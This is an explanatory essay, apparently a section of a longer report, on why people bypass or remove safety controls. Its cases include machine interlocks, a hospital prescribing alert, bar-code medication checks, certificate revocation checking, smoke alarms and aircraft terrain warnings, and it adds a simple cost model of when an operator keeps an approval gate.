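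Apfeld and colleagues counted 60 machines with no safe way to do the necessary manual work among the 100 whose safety devices were defeated in automatic operation, and 63 among the 82 defeated in other modes. The share is much lower in another chapter of the same study, at about 30 to 40%. The form may explain part of the discrepancy. Inspectors were supposed to tick the jobs for which a safe way existed, so a blank could mean either that there was none or that nobody had answered. Even by the lower figure, a large minority of these operators could not have done the job with the device active.

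The remaining 40 machines in the first group and 19 in the second did offer a safe way to do the job, but operators defeated their safety devices anyway. On the computer-controlled lathes and milling machines among the 40, the usual complaint was slower work (7 of 12). On the machining centres, which are larger milling machines that change their own tools, the usual complaint was a poor view of the workpiece (5 of 8). The researchers doubted this complaint, because coolant and chips hide the workpiece even with the door open.

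In 68 cases, respondents to the study estimated how much longer it would take to clear a fault without defeating a safety device. The average was 59% longer, which would delay the job but not stall it. The answers ranged from zero to 600%, so a few very high ones pull up the average.

The bypass claim is therefore true of machines but too narrow. Operators bypass devices that make a job impossible, but they also bypass devices that only slow it down. A guarantee that the job can eventually be finished would not satisfy them.

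Stricter rules may have led operators to defeat safety devices more often. Of the machines with defeated devices, 58% dated from 1995 or later, and Apfeld and colleagues suspected that manufacturers had responded to the European Machinery Directive, which became binding that year, by enclosing their machines. This is plausible, but without the ages of machines whose devices were intact, the sample can't show that devices on newer machines were more likely to be defeated.

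### Assessing the incentive, one job at a time

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, asks designers to look for the motive before anybody acts on it. The current edition dates from 2024. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide by a maker of interlocks, describes the previous edition's method as a four-step process:

1. Choose and install the interlock properly, for instance by fixing the switch and its actuator so that they are hard to remove.
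2. Look for any remaining motive to defeat it. List every job on the machine and the operating modes that permit it, and ask whether an operator can do it there with the interlock active. If so, ask what the operator would gain from defeating the interlock, such as speed, precision or a better view.
3. Remove or reduce the motive by changing the design, for instance by adding an operating mode.
4. If a motive remains, make defeating harder, for instance with hidden or coded switches.

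The order of the last two steps matters. Apfeld and colleagues expected that as long as a machine could run only with its guards defeated, people would respond to obstacles by finding other ways to defeat the guards.

Their close examination of one machining centre shows how such an assessment works. The owner used the machine to finish large one-off moulds to an accuracy of a hundredth of a millimetre. Before each run, the operator had to steer the cutter by hand to a starting point inside a recess in the mould. The cutter had to turn at no less than 5,000 revolutions per minute, or it would break when it touched the metal. With the door closed, the operator couldn't see well enough through the window. With the door open, set-up mode allowed only 50 revolutions per minute. The operator couldn't do the job in either mode, so a spare actuator was kept permanently in the door switch.

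Apfeld and colleagues considered four changes, including touch probes, a camera and an extra operating mode. The probes could find the starting point with the door closed, but programming them for a single mould would cost too much, and they might not be accurate enough. A camera would get dirty and would not show depth. The extra mode would allow restricted movement with the door open while the operator holds down an enabling button. It removes the incentive to defeat the safety device only if its speed limit is high enough for the cutter, and it needed a suitable control system, which the owner should have ordered with the machine.

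The owner preferred the fourth option, a "process observation" mode without the button, but the researchers wanted the safer options exhausted first. They warned that, without training and discipline, this mode quickly becomes the only one people use, even for jobs they could do with the ordinary guards in place. A fallback mode can therefore remove much of an interlock's protection even when the interlock is still installed.

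The same study describes several lathe jobs that were impossible with the safety device because they needed far more than the 50 revolutions permitted with the door open. The table also lists jobs that the device only slowed or made harder.

| Job | With the device active | Change that could remove the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the starting point in a recessed mould | Impossible: needs 5,000 revolutions per minute and a clear view | Restricted mode with an enabling button, if its speed limit allows |
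| Smoothing a part on a lathe with emery cloth | Impossible: needs over 1,000 revolutions per minute with the door open | Special mode with restricted movements and extra working rules |
| Shaping the jaws that hold the workpiece | Usually impossible: needs over 500 revolutions per minute and manual control | Special mode, or in some cases a program that runs with the door closed |
| Clearing a fault | Often slower, by an estimated 59% on average | Simpler fault-finding and safe slow movement |
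| Watching an ordinary cut | Harder: poor window and lighting | Better visibility, or a camera |

An enabling button would not help an operator using emery cloth, because the operator needs both hands to hold the board the cloth is wrapped around. Somebody has to watch the job before deciding that a fallback allows it to be done.

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive, requires that guards not be easy to bypass and that they block the view of the work as little as possible. If a job requires the machine to run with a guard open, the manufacturer must normally provide a mode that disables all other modes, reduces the risk, and allows dangerous movements only while the operator holds a control.

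### Testing the assessment

Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020), in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, tried a version of the method in four companies. Five safety practitioners used it to assess 37 activities on 18 machines. For each safeguard, they recorded whether people already bypassed it, then rated each of 72 possible incentives as having no effect, a slight effect or a significant effect. A spreadsheet converted the answers into a probability of bypassing, from low to high.

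All four companies considered the resulting levels accurate. Three found the list of incentives satisfactory, and three found the tool easy to use. One said the tool was not appropriate for estimating the probability of bypassing.

The tool assigns its two highest levels only to safeguards that people already bypass, so the practitioners were partly confirming what they had just entered, which weakens their support for the tool. A safeguard that nobody has bypassed yet can score no higher than "moderate", however strong the incentives to bypass it. The method is useful for finding reasons for bypassing and choosing repairs, but this test could not show that it predicts bypassing.

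Unlike the German study, the published ratings also cover safeguards that people left alone. Of the 46 combinations of an activity and a safeguard, 20 were bypassed. The practitioners marked "safeguard removal is necessary", because no suitable operating mode existed, for 17 of those 20 and for only 7 of the other 26. This fits the idea that people bypass safeguards when they can't do the job otherwise. But convenience shows almost the same pattern, 18 of 20 against 7 of 26, and the practitioners already knew which safeguards people bypassed when they rated the incentives. Since both reasons were present in nearly every bypassed case, the ratings can't show which mattered more.

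### The train near Wootton Bassett

A train crew in England disabled a safety device that did not make their job impossible. On 7 March 2015, their steam-hauled charter train was approaching a temporary speed restriction near Wootton Bassett, in the south-west. Britain's Automatic Warning System sounds an alert in the cab at such places and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't acknowledge it in time. The driver didn't, and the brakes came on. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, the official investigator, the driver and fireman isolated the system instead of letting the train stop. This released the brakes after the train had slowed by only about 8 miles per hour.

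The train could have stopped and then continued with a delay. The isolation also disabled a second system, which brakes a train that approaches a red signal too fast. The train soon passed a signal at caution without slowing enough. The driver braked fully on seeing that the next signal was red, but the train passed it and stopped across the junction beyond. Another train had already cleared the junction, and nobody was hurt.

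## What happened when hospital software and web security checks blocked ordinary work?

Two Philadelphia hospitals stopped using an effective prescribing alert because it delayed treatment for four patients. Other American hospitals kept a bar-code check even though nurses overrode it for about one medication in ten. Because certificate checks were unreliable, browser makers let connections proceed when a check got no answer, which made the checks nearly useless against an attacker. The largest certificate authority closed its checking service in 2025. Apple kept a similar check on Macs after a slow server froze applications in 2020, but made Macs contact the server less often.

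### An alert that blocked a drug combination

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Prescribing software normally warns clinicians about such combinations, but they ignore many of the warnings, especially those they consider clinically unimportant, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). (Repeated permission prompts from AI agents raise a similar problem.)

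In 2006, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues began testing an alert that was harder to ignore. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes the design. If a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once, the software blocked the order with a pop-up window. The clinician could get past the block by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by leaving the software and phoning a pharmacist. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop", a block that clinicians can bypass only through a deliberately inconvenient procedure.

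The researchers randomly assigned half of 1,981 clinicians to the new alert. The other half kept the usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs. A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The desired response followed 111 of 194 alerts in the new group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the other (13.5%).

The result is only a partial measure of the alert's performance, because an order that stayed blocked counted as a success even if the patient urgently needed the drug. Strom estimated that about 300 patients a year receive both drugs, and some of them, such as certain HIV patients, need both.

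In four cases the new alert delayed a drug that the patient needed immediately, twice the antibiotic and twice warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, although Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm. Clinicians could have called the pharmacist to release the order, but an override doesn't guarantee progress if it depends on a busy person taking an extra step.

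Such harm seems unusual. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that prescribing improved in almost all of them and singled out this trial for its treatment delays. But few hospitals use alerts that clinicians can't simply dismiss, so most of the studies probably had little chance of finding such delays.

The university's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it was so confident in the alert that withholding it from half the clinicians seemed unethical. It let the trial go ahead only on condition that somebody monitored it for harm. After the four delays, the board ended the trial on 13 February 2007, about six months into a planned seven.

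Stopping a seven-month trial a few weeks early barely counts as removing the alert. It matters more that the hospitals then stayed with the pharmacist's phone call, which had produced the desired response less than a quarter as often as the alert. They had seen four delays in 194 alerts, or about 2%, and the response rates did not show how many bleeds the alert had prevented. The board stopped the alert because waiting had become a risk to patients, not because clinicians were frustrated.

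### Bar codes at the bedside

Bar-code systems check a medicine just before the patient takes it. The nurse scans a code on the medicine and another on the patient's wristband, and the software compares both with the electronic record. If the patient, drug, dose, route or time doesn't match, the software shows an alert. The nurse can correct the mistake or override the alert and record a reason, much as hospital staff can open restricted patient records in an emergency and explain afterwards.

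In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied barcode systems for giving medicines at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. Because staff often conceal workarounds, the researchers combined five methods. They observed and shadowed nurses giving medicines, interviewed nurses and other staff, and sat in on hospital meetings. They also took part in one hospital's systematic search for ways the process could fail, and analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals.

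They found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the patient or reading the label. In another, nurses recorded a medicine as given before the patient had swallowed it. The other seven changed the procedure. Nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband codes on doorjambs, carts and clipboards, or wore them on their sleeves. They carried several patients' medicines at once, scanned one package twice instead of scanning two, and muted alarms that might wake people.

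In December 2005, nurses at the four hospitals overrode the check for 10.3% of medications (31,772 of 307,698) and 4.2% of patient identifications (6,035 of 142,203). These figures understate how often nurses bypassed the check, because scanning a copied wristband at the nursing station leaves a record that looks like a proper bedside scan. This makes the copy more dangerous than an override, which is recorded as one.

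Koppel and colleagues listed 31 probable causes. The table groups some of them by the kind of hold-up they produced and gives the number of overrides that nurses attributed to each cause. Some overrides count under more than one cause.

| Cause | Kind of hold-up | Patient overrides | Medication overrides |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wristband missing or unreadable | Stall | 3,631 | – |
| Bar code on medicine missing or unreadable | Stall | – | 5,062 |
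| Dead battery, broken or missing equipment | Stall | 1,334 | 575 |
| No connection or no way to scan in that location | Stall | 373 | 13 |
| Order not yet in the system | Stall | 7 | 8 |
| Code would not scan, cause unspecified | Unclear | 318 | 24,620 |
| Dose or form supplied differs from the order | Often a false block | – | 1,098 |
| Scanning slower or harder than other methods | Delay or extra effort | 12 | 35 |

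If a scanner is dead or a patient's wristband is chewed, the nurse can't complete the check until somebody repairs or replaces it, and the nurse may not know when that will happen. An urgent spoken order can also stall the check. Even if the nurse has the right medicine and the right patient, the software has nothing to compare them with until a pharmacist enters the order. In these cases, only the override keeps the stalled check from stopping treatment.

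More than three quarters of the medication overrides are harder to classify, because the nurse reported that the code would not scan but did not say whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault. Some of these nurses may have faced a stall, while others may only have had to scan the code several times.

Staff blamed very few overrides on slow scanning, but this is weak evidence that slowness didn't matter. A nurse who skips a scan to save time has good reason to choose another explanation from the menu, and Koppel and colleagues caution that the records show staff's explanations, not how often each cause actually occurred. In their wider evidence, slow or difficult scanning contributed to 14 of the 15 workarounds. Stalls and ordinary inconvenience therefore both led staff to bypass scanning, just as both led workers to bypass machine guards.

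The hospitals kept the systems and repaired them. One hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines, and the manufacturers changed hardware and software in response to some of the findings. The systems also had a benefit that would have been hard to give up. Over the following year, at the four hospitals that had supplied the records, 23,828 alerts, or nearly four for every thousand scans, apparently led staff to correct a mismatch instead of overriding the alert.

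Koppel and colleagues advised hospitals to write a policy for cases where scanning isn't possible, and to make following the procedure easier than avoiding it. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review, still lists slower work, faulty bar codes, and trouble with devices and connections as problems. The override probably helped these systems survive, because staff could still treat patients when a battery died. But both products that Koppel and colleagues studied had an override, so their study can't show how long a system without one would have lasted.

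### Asking whether a certificate is still valid

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that the site belongs to the bank. It relies on a certificate, a signed statement by an organisation called a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that web address. In the early 2010s, certificates were typically valid for a year or two. A thief who copied the key during that time could impersonate the bank, so the authority would revoke the certificate, and browsers then needed a way to find out that it had been revoked.

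Authorities had always published lists of revoked certificates, but fetching a whole list while opening a page took too long. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which dates from 1999, let a browser ask about one certificate at a time. Huston (2026), in *Revocation*, describes the exchange, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The website sends its certificate, which contains the address of the authority's status server.
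2. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to that server.
3. The server returns a signed status: good, revoked or unknown.
4. If the status is good, the browser opens the page. If it is revoked, the browser refuses.

The page has to wait for the status to arrive. A successful check took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, according to ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser. This delay is irritating on a slow connection, but it doesn't stop the page from loading.

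If no status arrives, the browser can refuse the page or open it unchecked. Engineers call these choices *hard fail* and *soft fail*, the web's names for fail-closed and fail-open. A hard fail can cause a stall on public Wi-Fi. A hotel may require guests to sign in on a secure web page and block all other traffic until they do, including traffic to the authority's server. A browser that insisted on the check would refuse to open the sign-in page, because it could not check the page's certificate until the guest had signed in.

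Langley gave a second reason in ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011). If a large certificate authority's status servers were down for six hours, a hard fail would disable large parts of the secure web. Websites might then hesitate to use encrypted connections at all. This forecast is a version of the bypass claim in which the control abandoned is encryption, which is much more valuable than revocation checking.

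The servers were unreliable. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, attributes this to the main browsers taking years to adopt the protocol, so certificate authorities received little traffic and invested little in their servers. When browsers began to use the servers, performance problems were common. Outages still happen. Google Trust Services (2026), Google's certificate authority, recorded an 82-minute outage on 15 April 2026.

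### Carrying on without an answer

Browser makers chose soft fail. In 2011, Langley tested this in practice with a simple tool that returned an error to every revocation check. Internet Explorer and Safari opened the page with no sign of a problem. Firefox also opened it, but without the marker it normally showed for certain higher-grade certificates. Chrome on Windows showed a small warning that Langley expected many people to ignore.

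This choice defeats the purpose of the check, which Langley compared to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A thief who has the bank's key and controls the Wi-Fi in a café can intercept a customer's connection to the bank and also block the query to the authority. The browser then gets no answer, soft-fails, and accepts the revoked certificate.

Soft-fail checks can still stop an attacker close to the bank's server, who can intercept traffic to the bank but not customers' queries to the certificate authority. Langley considered this a minor benefit because such an attacker can get new certificates from other authorities anyway.

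GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* disagrees with the browser makers. It recommends the hard-fail setting that Firefox offered as an option, and reports that GRC's own staff had used it without a single problem since it appeared. This is a counterexample to the idea that a hard fail was unworkable. But these were willing users who knew which setting to turn off if a page failed to open, and browser makers also have to plan for everyone else.

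A technique called stapling might have saved the protocol. The website fetches the signed status in advance and sends it with the certificate, so the visitor's browser doesn't have to wait for a separate reply. From 2015, a marking called Must-Staple could require browsers to reject a certificate that arrived without a fresh status, which would have made blocking the query pointless. Firefox supported the marking, but Chrome and Safari did not, and Ristić suspects that one reason was poor support for stapling in popular web server software.

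Chrome dropped the routine checks in 2012. Other browsers kept theirs for years, so a control that fails open can stay installed for a long time while giving little protection.

### How the service ended

In August 2023, the industry body that sets rules for web certificates voted to make OCSP optional. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, announced in July 2024 that it would end its OCSP service. Its director, Aas (2024), wrote in *Intent to End OCSP Service* that websites and their visitors would not be affected, though some other software might be. This suggests that OCSP had been giving those visitors little protection.

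Let's Encrypt removed the status server's address from new certificates in May 2025, waited for the old ones to expire, and switched the servers off on 6 August. Aas (2025) reports in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that the servers handled about 340 billion requests a month at their peak that year. Aas gives privacy as the main reason for closing them, because every query showed the authority which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The cost and complexity of running the service were also reasons.

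Aas does not give stalled pages as a reason, and by 2025 there could have been few of them, since browsers had ignored missing answers for more than a decade. The danger of stalling contributed earlier, by leading browser makers to choose soft fail. Soft fail removed most of the security benefit, which left little to justify the loss of privacy and the expense. Ristić says explicitly that OCSP cost Let's Encrypt money without making anyone more secure. But a strictly enforced check would have leaked the same information, so privacy might have ended the service anyway.

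Other authorities have followed. HARICA announced its withdrawal in a notice that RedIRIS (2026) published. Besides privacy, the notice mentions slow or unreachable servers, which can delay connections under soft fail and break them under hard fail. Google Trust Services postponed its withdrawal to May 2026 because some customers needed more time to stop depending on the protocol, according to its October 2025 notice.

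### A check that does not wait for a server

Browsers have gone back to lists, but they now download them before a page is opened. Firefox downloads a compressed record of all known revoked certificates, updates it every 12 hours, and looks up each certificate on the user's own computer. The lookup works even if the authority's server is down. The hotel guest's browser can also check the sign-in page's certificate before the guest signs in.

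Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) explains why this took so long. The authorities' full lists total about 300 megabytes, far too much for every user to download daily. A compressed list that Mozilla tested in 2020 also used too much bandwidth. The current version needs about 300 kilobytes a day. As Firefox moved to it, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

The local list is also harder to defeat, because an attacker in a café can block a query but can't remove a list the browser downloaded the night before. To keep a revocation off the list, the attacker would have to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, as Langley pointed out about Chrome's similar scheme.

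A list can be up to 12 hours out of date. But OCSP answers could also be out of date, because authorities prepared them in advance. Ristić found that answers from several popular authorities were valid for about seven days. The new method therefore improves both progress and safety, which the choice between hard fail and soft fail could not do. Coverage still varies, and Mozilla reports that Chrome's hand-picked list contains only about 1% of revocations.

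Certificates can also expire so soon that revocation hardly matters. In 2011, Langley suggested issuing certificates for a few days at a time and revoking them by not renewing them. An authority could then be offline for six hours without disrupting anyone. Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). They remain optional because not every website has automated its renewals.

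A short-lived certificate still fails closed, because browsers will reject the site if renewals stop for a week. But the website's operator has days to notice and repair the fault, whereas a visitor waiting for an OCSP answer could not fix the certificate authority's server. Longer certificate lifetimes are shrinking too. Let's Encrypt still issues 90-day certificates by default, but industry rules will limit all certificates to 47 days from March 2029, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

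### The day Mac applications would not open

Apple used the same protocol to check certificates for Mac applications. Developers who distribute Mac applications outside Apple's App Store sign them with a certificate from Apple. When somebody opens one, the Mac may check with Apple's server that the certificate is still valid. If a developer turns out to be distributing malicious software, Apple can revoke the certificate and block the software within minutes.

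On 12 November 2020, applications on Macs around the world began to hang when people tried to open them. Lawler (2020), in *Apple's Gatekeeper Issues Might Have Slowed Down Your Mac Earlier*, reported that the trouble lasted about half an hour, while The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) reported that Apple's certificate-checking server was down for several hours. Users did not know what they were waiting for, and some suspected that their computers were broken.

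Apple had designed the check to fail open, so a Mac with no internet connection skipped it and opened the application (Daring Fireball, 2020). But on that day Apple's server was reachable and extremely slow, so the Macs kept waiting for it. A fail-open rule therefore needs a time limit, and Apple's was too long for ordinary tasks such as opening a text editor.

*Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), a collection of posts from that week, records how people responded. The developer Jeff Johnson traced the problem to the certificate server and found that applications immediately opened normally if he blocked the connection or disconnected from the internet. Others published instructions for blocking the server's address. One poster warned people not to leave the block in place, because their Macs would no longer receive information about revoked certificates. Quick fixes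 on the German metalworking machines were also often left in place after the job they were meant for.

Apple fixed the fault on its own servers. It blamed a configuration error that had stopped Macs from storing recent answers, combined with an unrelated fault in its delivery network, according to iMore's *Apple addresses Mac privacy concerns, promises new encrypted protocol*. Apple also let Macs reuse an answer for 12 hours instead of five minutes, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple should help Ukraine by fulfilling its promises* (2022). People can now open an application they have used recently even if the server is slow, but a Mac may keep trusting a newly revoked developer for half a day.

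Within days of the outage, Apple promised three further changes over the next year: encrypted checks, strong protection against server failure, and a setting to turn the checks off. It introduced encryption, as 9to5Mac confirms, but never delivered the setting. By late September 2023, Apple had removed that promise from its support page, as *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) documents. The current version of the page, *Safely open apps on your Mac*, still describes online certificate checks.

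The check is still in place several years after a worldwide stall. Reusing answers for longer may have helped it survive by making another stall less likely, which would fit the durability claim. But Apple decides what Mac users can switch off, so the check's survival is poor evidence that users would have kept it.

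## Is stalling what gets controls removed, or is it something else?

Stalling is one of several causes, but the strongest evidence is for a different one, false alarms. In two American trials, researchers randomly assigned each household a type of smoke alarm. The type that cooking sets off more easily was less likely to be working later, often because its battery was missing. People seem to keep a control when its burden is smaller than the loss they expect without it. Waiting can be a large part of that burden, but limiting the wait doesn't guarantee that a control will last. After four trading days, China suspended a stock market control that had strict time limits, while American factories have for decades used a machine lock that can stay on indefinitely.

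### Four rival explanations

False alarms can lead people to ignore a control or switch it off, even if it never makes them wait. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), call this disuse. They name false alarms as a common cause and point out that designers often ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangerous situations and also sounds in 5% of safe ones. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, then 1,000 situations produce about one true alarm and 50 false ones, so about 98% of alarms are false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) warns of a "cry wolf" effect in air traffic control, where frequent false alerts may lead controllers to disregard real ones.

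People may also drop a control because it takes too much effort. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as moving within a space with three edges: economic failure, an unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe practice. Managers' push for savings moves work away from economic failure, and workers' search for easier methods moves it away from overload. Both move it towards the limit of safe practice. If a plant has several layers of protection, skipping one has no visible effect, so Rasmussen expected the layers to decay wherever pressure to cut costs dominates. A control can decay this way without ever stalling anyone. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the reasoning is coherent, but not that real workplaces behave this way.

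Effort also adds up across controls. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits to the employee, and the employee's beliefs about the drawbacks and benefits to the company. They proposed that companies manage compliance like a financial budget, because employees will put up with only so much. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the same research, adds that the burden accumulates over tasks and that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden a researcher can measure. An employee might therefore accept a ten-minute wait at a gate in January and bypass the same gate in June, after the company has introduced two new password rules. A study of the gate alone would attribute the bypass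 to the wait and miss the effect of the password rules.

People may also remove controls because the penalties are weak. If nothing happens to those who switch a control off, even a small inconvenience may be reason enough. DGUV's figures for workplaces with tolerant managers fit this explanation. But stricter penalties still work only if somebody notices the breach, and they give people a reason to hide what they do. Rasmussen similarly thought that safety campaigns work only while the pressure continues. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, criticise companies that still manage security by forbidding behaviour and punishing employees who break the rules.

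Finally, the harm may fall on someone other than the person who bypasses the control. An operator who bypasses a machine's safety guard risks their own hand, but an employee who shares a password to save time mostly puts the company and its customers at risk.

These explanations compete with stalling but also overlap with it. Waiting is a form of effort, and a false alarm can cause a wait. The four delays that ended the trial in the Philadelphia hospitals were also false blocks.

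### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers helps separate the explanations. Suppose the approval gate on the customer database stalls four times a month, for 30 minutes each time, and the operator's time is worth $100 an hour. The operator is whoever can switch the gate off. The gate prevents $500 of expected harm a month, of which the operator would bear $50 and customers the rest.

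Let $n$ be the number of stalls, $t$ the length of each in hours, $w$ the hourly cost, $H$ the harm prevented and $s$ the operator's share of it. An operator who considers only their own costs keeps the gate if

$$n\,t\,w < s\,H.$$

Here the left side is $4 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 200$ and the right side is $0.1 \times 500 = 50$. The operator removes the gate and is $150 a month better off. As a group, everyone affected, including the operator, is $300 a month worse off, because the gate prevented $500 of harm at a cost of $200.

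If the company caps each wait at five minutes, the cost falls to about $33 and the company keeps the gate. The break-even point is 7.5 minutes, so the company would still remove the gate with a ten-minute cap, even though that cap would cut the cost by two thirds.

| Arrangement | Monthly cost to the operator | Monthly loss the operator avoids | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Four waits of 30 minutes | $200 | $50 | Removed |
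| Waits capped at 10 minutes | $67 | $50 | Removed |
| Waits capped at 5 minutes | $33 | $50 | Kept |
| Operator bears half of the harm | $200 | $250 | Kept |
| 10% monthly chance of a $2,000 fine for removal | $200 | $250 | Kept |
| Promise that every wait eventually ends | $200 | $50 | Removed |
| Waits capped at 5 minutes, plus 300 ten-second prompts | $117 | $50 | Removed |

Making the operator bear more than 40% of the harm ($200) keeps the control in place without shortening any wait. A fine can have the same effect if the operator believes somebody will notice that the control has been removed.

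A promise that every wait will eventually end changes nothing, because the 30-minute waits already end. Such a promise doesn't even keep the average wait finite. Suppose that half of all waits last one hour, a quarter last two hours, an eighth last four hours, and so on. Every wait ends, but the average is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 4 + \dots = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \dots,$$

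which grows without limit. An operator with only this promise can't put a figure on next month's cost.

The row with the prompts is a problem for the durability claim. The 300 interruptions of ten seconds each take 50 minutes, or about $83, and no cap on waiting reduces that total. A progress guarantee keeps a gate from being removed only if the gate is expensive because of waiting.

The cap may also weaken the gate. If the gate opens by itself after five minutes, it will let through some fraction $f$ of the harm. The operator then avoids a loss of only $50(1-f)$ dollars, which is more than $33 only while $f$ is below one third. So a fail-open rule that lets through half of the harm would halve the gate's protection and also remove the operator's reason to keep it. If the gate instead rejects the change after five minutes, it keeps its full protection, but the operator loses the change, and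 the model leaves out that cost.

Real operators don't do this arithmetic. If perceived disruption matters more to them than measured disruption, one terrible Friday may count for more than the monthly average. A reliable cap would then be more valuable than the model suggests, because it rules out days like that.

### Two kinds of smoke alarm

Smoke alarms provide better causal evidence than most workplaces because researchers can randomly assign which kind people get. Ionization alarms react quickly to the fine particles from flames, so they also react quickly to frying. Photoelectric alarms often react sooner to smouldering fires and are less sensitive to cooking.

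In *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* (2008), Mueller, Sidman and colleagues installed either ionization or photoelectric alarms in 761 low- to middle-income households in King County, Washington. After nine months, 20% of the ionization alarms were not working, compared with 5% of the photoelectric alarms. For both types, the most common reason was a missing or disconnected battery. After 15 months, ionization alarms were 2.7 times as likely as photoelectric alarms to be not working or missing (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.1). The result held regardless of education and of whether smokers, small children or older people lived in the home. Because households were assigned their alarms at random, careless households are unlikely to explain the difference. According to *Not all smoke alarms created equal* (Tormey, 2008), ionization alarms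 were the most common type in American homes.

In *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?*, Yang, Jones and colleagues looked more closely at the reason in a longer trial in rural Iowa. They tested the alarm nearest the kitchen in 628 homes after 42 months and found 80.0% of the ionization alarms and 86.4% of the photoelectric alarms still working. Owners reported at least one nuisance alarm in the past year for 25.6% of the ionization alarms and 13.3% of the photoelectric alarms, and alarms with such a report had about half the odds of still working as those without one. When they adjusted for nuisance alarms, the effect of alarm type shrank by a little over 15% and was no longer statistically significant.

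This supports the false-alarm explanation less firmly than it may seem to, because most of the estimated effect of alarm type remained after the adjustment, even though it was no longer statistically significant. On the other hand, the owners' reports probably missed some of the nuisance that mattered, since an alarm disabled in the second year couldn't sound in the fourth.

The Iowa trial also assigned batteries at random. Longer-lasting lithium batteries raised the share of working alarms by 7.9 percentage points, and adjusting for nuisance alarms hardly changed that figure. This fits the effort explanation, since owners have fewer batteries to replace. However, some of the failed alarms may just have had flat batteries, so the difference may partly reflect neglect rather than deliberate removal.

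A London trial of 2,145 households on two public housing estates found the opposite result for alarm type (Rowland, Curtis and Sculpher, 2002, *Prevalence of working smoke alarms in local authority inner city housing*). After 15 months, the odds of having a working alarm were 2.24 times as high for homes with ionization alarms as for homes with optical (photoelectric) ones. Lithium batteries again helped, with an odds ratio of 2.20.

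One possible explanation is the pause button, which silences the alarm for a while. Two of the three ionization models in London had one, and neither optical model did. In *Putting public health evidence into practice*, Roberts, Curtis and colleagues report that the share of alarms still working ranged from 36% for optical alarms with a zinc battery to 66% for ionization alarms with a lithium battery and a pause button. A pause button is close to a progress guarantee for cooks, because it lets them keep cooking without removing the alarm. But Rowland and colleagues identified the sensor and the battery, not the button, as independent factors, so this explanation is doubtful.

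Roberts and colleagues also interviewed 48 adults who had received the alarms. People described being frightened by a noise they couldn't stop. One woman over 65 wrote that her alarm sounded for an hour after she cooked dinner, even though she fanned it with towels and then used an electric fan. Another participant broke hers with a broom. Some alarms were too high to reach, so people who couldn't climb a ladder couldn't use the pause button.

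These trials tested nuisance rather than stalling, since a smoke alarm doesn't prevent anyone from cooking, though a noise with no obvious end is somewhat like a stall. The American trials show that a design that bothers people less can stay in working order longer, but the London trial gives reason to doubt that the same design will bother people less everywhere.

### Terrain warnings in Alaska

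On 2 October 2016 a small commuter plane flew into a mountain near Togiak, Alaska, killing both pilots and their only passenger. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Crash of Ravn Connect Flight 3153*, the plane had a system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and the crew had probably silenced it for most or all of the flight.

The pilots silenced the warnings because the system gave one whenever the plane was less than 700 feet above the terrain, even though the company allowed them to fly as low as 500 feet in good visibility. A simulation of the flight produced warnings almost continuously. A cockpit switch silenced them all, and the company let pilots use it routinely. Infotel quoted the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying of the pilots, "They had to inhibit it."

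The case best fits the false-alarm explanation. The warnings didn't stall the flight, since the pilots could keep flying while the alarm sounded, and the harm didn't fall only on other people, since the pilots were in the plane. The case also shows that a large personal stake may count for little when the danger seems remote on any given day. In the model's terms, the pilots would have borne much of the harm but may have estimated it as close to zero in clear weather.

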